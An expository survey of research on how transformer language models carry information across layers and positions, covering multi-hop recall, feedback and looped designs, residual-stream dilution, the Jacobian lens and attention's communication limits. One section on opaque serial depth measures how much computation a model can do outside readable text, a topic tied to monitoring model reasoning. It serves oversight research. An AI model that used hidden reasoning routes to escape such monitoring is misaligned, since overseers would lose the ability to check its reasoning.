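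For each model, they removed queries it could answer by a shortcut. For example, they removed the "Yoko Ono" query if the model still gave that answer without the word "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They then compared queries the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately. Each group contained between 172 and 656 queries per model.

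They used Patchscopes to look for the first layer whose state could make the model output each entity's name. They searched for the bridge entity at "Imagine", the last token of the first hop, and for the final answer at "is". The table gives the average of these layers, separately for queries the model answered correctly and incorrectly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine": correct / incorrect | Final answer at "is": correct / incorrect |
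|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared first, at "Imagine", and the answer later, at "is". This order fits a model that solves one hop after the other. The evidence that failures come from a late first hop is weaker. In failures, the bridge entity appeared at most three layers later in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. The averages also leave out queries where Patchscopes never found the entity, and it found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in only 41–78% of cases.

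The transfer between the two positions may matter as much as the first hop. Using attention knockout and two ways of reading states, the researchers detected relevant content passing from "Imagine" to "is" in 71–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers. In five of the six models, they first detected it earlier in failures than in successes. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, they first detected the transfer at layer 7.5 on average and the bridge entity at layer 11.9, so the transfer may often have happened before the state at "Imagine" represented Lennon. However, they used a looser test for failures, counting any change in the generated text as evidence that critical content had been blocked.

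### Back-patching

If a model fails because it runs out of suitable layers, giving a late state more layers should help. Biran and colleagues tried this with a method called back-patching. They recorded a state at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the state into a lower layer at the same position, so the layers above processed it a second time. This produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed queries when they patched the state at "Imagine" and for 36–62% when they patched the state at "is".

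A query counts as repaired in these figures if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. The researchers chose the best pair after seeing the answers, so 66% is what a perfect choice of layers could achieve for the most responsive model. Some repairs may be luck, since hundreds of altered runs give a model many chances to name a plausible person. Patching in unrelated states equally often would show how many repairs are due to luck. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

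In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "is" were most successful when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, where many layers could still process it. Patches at "Imagine" failed when they put the state into a high layer.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) partly confirms this account but adds a second cause of failure. It uses prompts with a different word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The causal mask prevents the position of "mother" from reading "spouse", so its state is the same as in "Mozart's mother is" and comes to favour "Maria", the bridge entity. On 568 questions about people, LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and the bridge entity 42.4% of the time.

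In the failures, the last position drew strongly on the "mother" position around layer 28. The remaining layers could still retrieve something about Maria's spouse, Leopold, and raised his score, but they raised Maria's more. The late layers therefore contained some of the necessary knowledge, but the second hop was too weak to overcome the first hop's result, Maria.

### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

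Both studies used two-hop questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used only questions where the model answered both the whole question and each individual step correctly. They found that the final answer could become decodable in an earlier layer than the bridge entities that should lead to it. The table gives the average first layer at which the first bridge entity can be decoded at the subject (the starting name in the question) and the final answer at the last token.

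| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

The trend is clear in Llama 3, where the answer to a four-hop question appears before even the first bridge entity. GPT-J shows no inversion by this measure, and only 42 of its four-hop questions qualified. But at the last token alone, the order in GPT-J's four-hop questions is exactly reversed, with the answer appearing at layer 9.5, the third bridge entity at 10.3, the second at 11.7 and the first at 13.0.

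To explain this, Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers recall many facts associated with the words of the question, including facts from later hops, and that attention in higher layers then selects the answer. When they corrupted individual states in an otherwise normal run, the probability of the right answer fell, which shows that early states at the last tokens contribute to it.

A simpler possibility is that some answers are easy to guess. A long question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers, and one of them may be strongly associated with the name at the start. Keeping every question the model answers correctly would include these guesses, whereas Biran and colleagues filtered out many of them. Patchscopes also gives noisy results for states from very low layers, but the inversion in Llama 3's four-hop questions remained after Liu and colleagues filtered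 the noise.

The results rule out the general claim that models always resolve each hop in higher layers than the last. The timing constraint still holds because it follows from the architecture. If an answer really depends on a bridge entity, the model has to find that entity in a layer below the one that uses it. A model can avoid this constraint by reaching the answer through association, but not when the facts are new or the association leads to the wrong person. Liu and colleagues found no inversion for two hops, so the order that Biran and colleagues observed also still holds.

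### The emitted token

In a standard transformer, information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model writes, whose embedding enters the first layer at the next position. If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers, the second lookup, about Lennon, can use every layer. Biran and colleagues expect chain of thought, in which the model writes out such intermediate steps, to be far more effective than back-patching for multi-hop questions.

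The route is narrow because, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 3,900 tokens could carry. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because storage size doesn't measure how much useful content a vector holds. A few tokens are enough for a name, but the limit matters more for results that are hard to put into words, such as a set of half-confirmed guesses about what an earlier passage meant. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on the full-bandwidth transformer that the model then has to use tokens to describe its intermediate state or compute it again at every position.

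### Writing late results back

Several designs add a wider route from late layers to early ones. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, tested whether an existing model can use one without changes to its weights. An earlier method, Recirculation, copied a deep state into a lower layer. But the residual stream is a running sum, so a deep state also contains everything that the lower layer already had. Ye and colleagues therefore wrote back only what the layers in between had added:

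$$\Delta_{d\to s} = z_s - z_d$$

Here $z_d$ is the state at the lower layer and $z_s$ is the state at the higher one. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers wrote states from layer 18 into layer 9 and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Written into layer 9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.69 |
| The state from layer 9 itself | 23.90 |
| The state from layer 18 | 22.79 |
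| The difference between the two | 21.86 |

The second row is the important control because it shows that writing a state back does not help by itself, so the improvement comes from the later computation. The lower layers could use the written-back state even though they were never trained on such input.

Their full method, ReFlux, trains a small router to decide which differences to write back, where and how strongly, while the language model stays frozen. It raised average accuracy by 2.1–2.3 points on reasoning tests and by 4.7 points on multi-hop questions. This version processes each token again. A streaming version, which passes the differences to later tokens instead, kept most of the gain and added only 2–8% to generation time. In a separate test on books, with fixed routes, the benefit shrank as the context grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Ye and colleagues suggest that a longer context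 leaves less room for improvement.

Yu and colleagues added an attention operation that lets layer 6 read the states of all higher layers at every position. The model runs once to produce these states and then again to use them. On the two-hop questions, training this addition raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 11.5% to 47.8%. For the Mozart question, the new attention brought states from layers 27–30 at "mother" down to layer 6 at the last token, which should fix the error if the timing account is correct. But the baseline was the original model without any such training, so some of the gain may come from training on the task.

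They also trained small models from scratch to add two-digit numbers. A one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with the feedback route 93.8%. The last two scores are similar partly because the feedback model runs its single layer twice.

### Adding feedback late in training

The full-bandwidth transformer combines the top-layer state at each token with the embedding of the next token and feeds the result into the bottom layer. Exact training would have to process tokens one at a time, so Wang and colleagues approximate it. They train normally for the first 75% of the run, then make two or three passes over each text. Each pass processes all the tokens in parallel, using the top-layer states from the pass before.

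They compared models with a billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the standard model solved 62.9% of a set of school mathematics problems and the feedback model solved 67.9%. A standard model trained on twice as much text reached 68.4%. Training with the extra passes took about 1.28 times as much computation, so the feedback model came close to the longer-trained one with less computation. This improvement is not specific to long-range dependencies, but a test on synthetic sequences did target them. When the model processed the last few tokens with feedback, probes on its lower layers could identify content from the start of the sequence much better than without it.

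The top layer may not be the best source for feedback. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, fed back the output of one block (layer) at a time and measured the prediction loss. The best source was the seventh of eight blocks in one model and the eighth of ten in another. The final state is specialised for choosing the next token, and the next position receives that token anyway.

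Their own design lets the attention part and the MLP of every layer read the preceding token's results from the same depth and above. Across seventeen tests, a 4-billion-parameter model with this design averaged 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for full-bandwidth feedback and 45.1% for the standard model. The layers mostly read results from just above their own depth, and a simpler version that always read the nearest four results kept 89–94% of the reduction in loss. This suggests that much of the useful content in these models is produced only slightly above the layers that could use it, and seldom needs to travel from the top of the stack to the bottom.

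The new route requires about 1% more computation per generated token and 25% more in training. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that using the additional 25% to train a larger standard model on more text gives a comparable improvement.

### Looped models

A looped transformer runs the same group of layers several times. Eight layers run four times have the depth of a 32-layer model but the weights of only eight layers. A result from the end of round two is still available only to later rounds. But round three has the same MLPs as round one, so it can retrieve the facts that round one could. Looping removes the part of the timing problem that comes from storing different knowledge at different depths.

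Ouyang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Loopback Transformer*, compared looped models with standard ones that ran the same number of layers and trained on the same number of tokens. Their design loops only the middle layers, stores what each layer adds in each round, and uses attention to set how much each addition counts later. At five sizes from 191 million to 3 billion parameters, the looped model had a lower prediction loss than the standard model, even though it had 40–75% as many parameters, not counting the embeddings and output matrix. Reusing layers therefore need not harm prediction, even though it leaves less room to store facts. The experiments did not directly test the timing account, which would require checking whether the looped models answer more two-hop questions.

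### Opaque serial depth

These designs also change how much a model can compute before it writes anything that people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as the longest chain of elementary operations that passes through no interpretable step. Elementary operations include adding or multiplying two numbers and applying a function to one number. Adding eight numbers takes a chain of three additions, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes a chain of about $\log_2 n$ additions.

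For Google's Gemma 3 models, this gives upper limits of between 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest, with $T$ tokens of text, is

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps, which gives the model hardly any more depth in which to process the extra text.

The table shows how the depth grows for different designs, with $L$ layers of width $D$ and constant factors left out.

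| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that writes text | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Model with recurrent layers | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Looped transformer | depth of one round × number of rounds |
| Model that feeds back its final state, without readable tokens, for $n$ steps | $n\,L(\log T+\log D)$ |

Feedback does not make generation as a whole deeper. Wang and colleagues note that producing $T$ tokens takes a chain of about $T\times L$ layers with or without it. In a standard model, that chain has to pass through a written token after every $L$ layers. Feedback adds a second route alongside the tokens, and people can't read the information it carries.

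A model's measured depth depends on which steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over up to 48 rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as interpretable, about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they don't, the depth is roughly 48 times larger in the worst case, although the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

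Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training to decide which steps count as interpretable. A step counts if the model learned in pretraining to produce ordinary text or similar media there, and if nobody has since added other kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else. The rule does not test whether the text stays understandable after further training, so the measure cannot replace tests of the written reasoning. The measure counts the steps available to a model, whether or not the model uses them, and does not show which layers hold the facts it needs.

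OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Some reports suggest that it uses loops. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling would equal years of growth in depth among models that reason only in text.

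## What survives from layer to layer within one position

A late layer can use an early result at the same position only if the residual stream still holds that result in a form the layer's weights can pick out. The stream has a fixed width. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is 4,096 numbers wide, and all 32 layers add to it.

### Many features in one vector

A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but models seem to represent far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they give features directions that are only nearly perpendicular and activate few of them at a time. If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and a direction $f_i$ of length 1, the state is

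$$h = \sum_i x_i f_i$$

A component that responds to feature $j$ takes the dot product of the state with $f_j$:

$$h\cdot f_j = x_j + \sum_{i\neq j} x_i\,(f_i\cdot f_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a dot product with a magnitude of roughly $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$. If 25 other features are active at strength 1, their interference is typically $\sqrt{25}/64\approx0.08$, and a feature of strength 1 stands out clearly. With 1,000 other active features, the interference is about 0.49, and it is hard to tell whether the feature is present. Superposition therefore limits how many features can be active at once much more than how many the model can represent.

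### How content fades

Let $u^{\ell}$ be everything that the attention and MLP of layer $\ell$ add at one position. Then

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+u^{\ell},\qquad h^{L}=h^0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}u^{\ell}$$

The normalization step before each attention and MLP part shrinks the earlier terms in this sum, because it rescales the whole state to a standard length. Adding later terms does not shrink them. If an early layer writes a component of length 4, and each later layer adds an update of length 4 that is perpendicular to everything before it, the state has length $4\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ updates.

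| Later updates | Length of the component | Length of the state | Component after rescaling the state to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 4 | 32 | 0.125 |

This dilution makes content harder to read but does not delete it. A late layer can compensate with weights eight times as large if no other layer has written in the component's direction. With superposition, other layers usually have written in that direction, and the larger weights amplify their interference too.

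A layer can also delete content by adding its negative, after which no later weights can recover it from that state. A layer can instead move content from one direction to another. Components whose weights match the old direction can then no longer read it, although a newly trained probe might.

### Seven directions out of 4,096

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how small changes to a state travel up the stack. The Jacobian of a layer, $J_\ell$, is a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of the incoming state on each number of the outgoing one. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect on the final state, here for layers numbered 0 to 31:

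$$P_\ell = J_{31}\cdots J_{\ell}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this product are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank counts how many directions account for most of the total:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers together.

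The open model OLMo 3 7B has public snapshots from its training, so the researchers could compare it with its untrained version. Over the full depth, the effective rank was about 326 before training and about 42 at the end of pretraining. Training therefore creates much of the narrowing. To find the cause, the researchers split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder that feeds content from one direction into another. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same total size gave a rank of 216, so the narrowing depends on learned structure.

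The same study indirectly supports dilution. When a state has a large norm, normalization makes a layer's output less sensitive to a change of a given size, so the layer should pass the change through mostly intact. In Llama, the ratio of the layer's own part of the Jacobian to the whole Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 across the layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the bottleneck limits how many independent features one run can carry from the embedding to the output scores. Effective rank doesn't support such a firm limit, because it depends on how unequally a map stretches different directions. If a map stretches one direction tenfold and leaves three others unchanged, its effective rank is only 1.2. None of the four directions is weakened, though, so a later component with suitable weights could read them all.

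A Jacobian also describes only tiny changes around one state. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" is a large change, and the directions that matter may differ from text to text. The researchers averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 text samples before multiplying, which can cancel directions that matter in only some of them. They also kept only the 512 largest singular values during the multiplication, so 436 is close to the highest figure the method could give.

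The main limitation for long-range dependencies is that each layer was run on a single token with no other text. Attention then always has a weight of 1 on that token, so no information can arrive from other positions. The result describes only how strongly a token's final state responds to small changes in its own earlier states, not how much that state can hold about a text.

### What the final scores reveal

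In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) studied what information remains at the top of the stack. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" An ideal compression would keep only the yes or no. They trained linear probes to recover other facts about the picture from the hidden states and from the model's highest logits (its scores for the next token).

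The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B. The first four columns show accuracy for the object in question, and the last shows the average error in the number of other objects.

| Read from | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden state | 78% | 100% | 78% | 83% | 0.73 |
| Top 2 scores | 14% | 37% | 51% | 55% | 1.78 |
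| Top 40 or so | 60% | 90% | 60% | 67% | 1.40 |
| Top 600 or so | 78% | 100% | 76% | 81% | 0.88 |

The two scores that decide the answer contain little besides the answer, but probes recovered almost as much about the object from a few hundred scores as from the best hidden state. They even recovered properties that the question did not mention, such as the size of the blue cylinder, though less accurately than those it did. Because the model computes the scores from the final state, that state must contain these details too. When the researchers simulated access to only the top 20 scores, as some commercial services offer, a probe still identified the colour 36% of the time.

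Attention in middle layers probably brought much of this content to the answer position, so it did not have to survive from the first layers. The experiment still shows that the last layers keep more information in a state than the next token requires.

### The last layer as a source

The final state can hold many details that are still hard to recover from it. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, a study of context compression, which replaces a long text with a few vectors so that a model can answer questions about it with less computation. Usually, a language model reads the text followed by extra compression tokens, and the final-layer states of those tokens become the summary. The researchers argue that useful content from lower layers fades as it passes through higher ones, which they call layerwise dilution.

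Their own compressor leaves the language model unchanged and combines the text's hidden states from all layers, with learned weights for each token. They also trained versions that could use only one of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct one, averaged over six question-answering datasets.

| Source of the summary | Score |
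|---|---|
| All layers | 66.6 |
| Embeddings only | 44.5 |
| Layer 5 only | 61.4 |
| Layer 9 only | 63.9 |
| Layer 14 only | 60.7 |
| Last layer only | 49.4 |

The last layer was almost as poor a source as the embeddings, which contain no context. This is plausibly because the last layer's state at each token is specialised for predicting the next token, as the feedback experiments of Xiong and colleagues also suggested.

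The drop doesn't measure how much information was lost, because each version had to learn to translate one layer's states into input for another language model. The last layer may hold the same facts in a form that a small compressor cannot translate. The evidence about compression tokens is also indirect, since these tests used the states of ordinary text tokens. In normal use, the last layer's low score doesn't matter for later positions, because they don't use that layer's states.

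### The Jacobian lens

The studies so far don't establish which part of a state the later layers use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes a method for finding one such part. The method looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

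Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for what the layers above usually do before it turns a state into words:

1. Take a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$, and compute the Jacobian from that state to the final state at every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for the layer.
3. Multiply a new state by this matrix, then apply the model's usual normalization and output matrix.

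With vectors written as columns, this gives

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of words. Averaging is essential because it picks out directions that tend to lead to a word in many contexts, not just in the prompt under study. The method also yields one direction per vocabulary entry, so researchers can remove the direction for "spider" from a state or replace it with the one for "ant".

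On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher layers.

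### The size of the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of a state that these directions can express. More precisely, the J-space is the set of all combinations of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Without the limit on their number, combinations could reproduce almost any state, because there are more vocabulary entries than dimensions.

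The J-space held meaningful content only from about layer 38 to layer 92, with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100. Below that range the lens gave mostly noise, and above it the next token replaced that content. Within the range, about 25 directions were typically active at once, but they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the states.

Twenty-five directions can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-space at any comma contained only about six of them across all layers in the range, and one or two in any single layer. On a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared in the J-space after the first few words, including animals the model had not read yet. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

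The J-space seems to matter much more than its small share of the state suggests. The researchers built directions for the unstated middle steps of 90 two-step questions and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's figure fell to 6%. The next MLP amplified J-space directions up to ten times as strongly as random ones. A component can therefore be a small part of a vector and still be easy to use, so its relative length is a poor measure of whether content has survived.

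### What breaks without the J-space

To test what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect intermediate content and not the answer.

| Little affected | Clearly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions (accuracy near zero with the widest cut) |
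| Copying an answer out of a passage | Answering trivia questions freely |
| Judging sentiment or grammar | Completing analogies and decoding a simple cipher |
| Most next-token predictions in ordinary text | Summaries, translation and sonnets |

On school mathematics problems, the cut hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the earlier finding that a written token gives later computation a new starting point. The cut also shifted the model's descriptions of experiences, whether its own or a fictional person's, from sensory language toward a list of events.

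The same fact could be inside or outside the J-space depending on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its states. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking line length. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and swapping the counts there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same kind of swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

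Content that the model needs can therefore survive outside the J-space. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens has difficulty with concepts that have no token of their own. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lower layers lack J-space content or hold it in a form that the lens cannot detect.

### The comparison with the brain

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark but had several reservations:

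- In the brain, content enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition. They did not think the paper had fully demonstrated this.
- Twenty-five active concepts seemed too many, since estimates for human working memory are typically three or four.
- The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model.
- Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within one pass.

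Later analyses partly answered the first two points. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of the embeddings for two countries. In low layers the state changed smoothly as the proportions changed, but from about layer 38 it switched sharply from one country to the other. The word lists suggested that the 25 directions form only a few coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers and written tokens may partly substitute for feedback.

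They also suggested a test of long-range dependencies. In the test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, as when "river" always ends a sequence that starts with "violin", and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may therefore help to link distant words, although the results do not show at which position or layer the link fails.

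Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but not the ones on arithmetic and poetry. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, which weakens the evidence that Qwen used the middle step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and had closely related answers, such as France and Paris. Nanda is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a shared space, but leaves open whether it resembles a workspace in the brain.

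### Designs that keep earlier layers readable

In a standard transformer, a layer receives one running sum and cannot separate what each earlier layer contributed. Several designs change this by making lower-layer results easier for higher layers to access. The write-back designs instead send late results down to lower layers.

*Attention Residuals* (2026), from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces the fixed sum with a weighted one. Each layer has a learned query vector $w_\ell$, which it compares with the normalized outputs of all earlier layers:

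$$h^{\ell}=\sum_{i<\ell}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,u^{i},\qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell}\propto\exp\big(w_\ell\cdot\mathrm{norm}(u^{i})\big)$$

The weights sum to one, so the state no longer grows with every addition, and layer 30 can give most of its weight to layer 5. A version that uses less memory groups the layers into blocks and applies the weights to the blocks' summed outputs. This version reached the same prediction loss as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation.

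Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance introduced in 2024, keep several residual streams per position, usually four. Each layer reads a learned mixture of the streams, adds its output to each with a learned weight, and mixes the streams with one another. One stream can then preserve early content while another changes quickly. In a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token, training reached the same loss 1.8 times as fast as with a single stream.

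The mixing can become unstable because the model multiplies the mixing matrices together across layers. In a 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that this could amplify signals about 3,000-fold. Its constrained version, *mHC* (2025), requires the entries of each matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so mixing can only average the streams. This reduced the largest amplification to about 1.6-fold. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard model scored 43.8, ordinary hyper-connections 48.9 and the constrained version 51.0. The constrained version took about 6.7% more training time.

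*Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (2026) instead extends the attention heads. A head can attend to the usual keys and values from its own layer and also to those that lower layers stored at the current position, with a single softmax over both sets. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average performance on ten tasks by 2.11% and increased computation by 3.7%.

These gains show that models can make good use of more direct access to lower layers, but not that ordinary models lose content they need, because the new connections also change training. Gradients reach lower layers by shorter routes, and a layer's output no longer has to be large to stand out in a sum over many layers. An ordinary model may preserve the same content but use part of its capacity to do so.

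Researchers could test this directly on questions that an ordinary model gets wrong. They would add a lower layer's output at one position back in at the same position in a higher layer, then check whether the answer improves more than it does with an unrelated vector of the same length. If it does, the content had become too weak or had disappeared by the higher layer. If not, the failure probably lies elsewhere, for example in the earlier step that should have brought the content to that position.

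## How much information can pass between positions

A position receives information from other positions only through attention. One attention head may be enough to bring in a single fact, such as the day of a meeting. Other questions depend on many tokens at once, such as whether most of 200 hotel reviews are positive, or whether a list of flights contains a route from one city to another. For these questions, the amount of information that attention can carry may limit what the model can answer.

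### Two people with half the input each

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds only part of the input. Each person can do unlimited computation alone.

Suppose Alice holds a string of 1,000 bits and Bob holds a number from 1 to 1,000. Bob has to name the bit at that place in Alice's string. If only Alice may speak, she has to send all 1,000 bits. With 999 bits she would have $2^{999}$ possible messages for $2^{1000}$ possible strings, so two different strings would share a message. If Bob's number is a place where those strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one. This is a pigeonhole argument, and most of the proofs below rely on it.

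If Bob may speak first, he can name the place in 10 bits, and Alice replies with a single bit. Attention resembles this second version because the query at a later position determines which earlier token the head reads. But a query can depend only on what its own position held in the layer below.

### Why one layer cannot combine two lookups

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, used this kind of argument to prove a limit for a single attention layer. Their prompts list facts such as "the mother of John is Helen" and "Helen is a doctor", then ask a question such as "what is the profession of John's mother?" One function, $g$, gives each person's mother, and another, $f$, gives each person's profession, so the answer is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is John. Each function covers $n$ items.

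In the proof, Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier has to find $f(g(x))$. All three know $x$. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace sends $g(x)$. Faye does not know $g(x)$, so her message has to let Xavier look up any item in $f$. There are $n^n$ possible functions, so she needs $\log_2 n^n = n\log_2 n$ bits. If she sends fewer, two functions share a message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them when $g(x)$ is an item on which they differ.

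An attention layer that could answer such questions would give Faye a shorter message. The output of a head at the question's token is a weighted average, which the three people can compute in parts:

$$y=\frac{F+G+X}{F'+G'+X'}$$

Here $F'$ is the sum of the exponentials of the attention scores for all tokens that describe $f$, and $F$ is the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. The other letters stand for the same sums over the tokens that Grace and Xavier hold. For each head, Faye has to send only $F$ and $F'$, which are $d+1$ numbers of $p$ bits each. With $H$ heads, her message has $H(d+1)p$ bits. The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

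$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n$$

In the theorem statement, $d$ is called the embedding dimension, but in the paper's definitions and proof it is the length of one head's output. With 32 heads, $d=128$ and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits, and the limit applies from about $n=5{,}300$. Taking $d$ to be the width of the whole residual stream, 4,096 in a model of this size, would give a threshold of about 124,000 instead. A prompt with 5,300 items per function has more than 10,000 sentences, which is long but fits into the context of many current models.

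The theorem guarantees only a modest number of errors. If the functions are random, the layer's error rate is at least

$$\frac{n\log_2 n-H(d+1)p}{3\,n\log_2 n}$$

This is about 17% for $n=10{,}000$ and never reaches one third. A real layer probably fails much earlier. In the proof, Faye can use any encoding that fits into her message, but the layer has to use weighted sums, which Peng and colleagues consider a very poor way to store a table.

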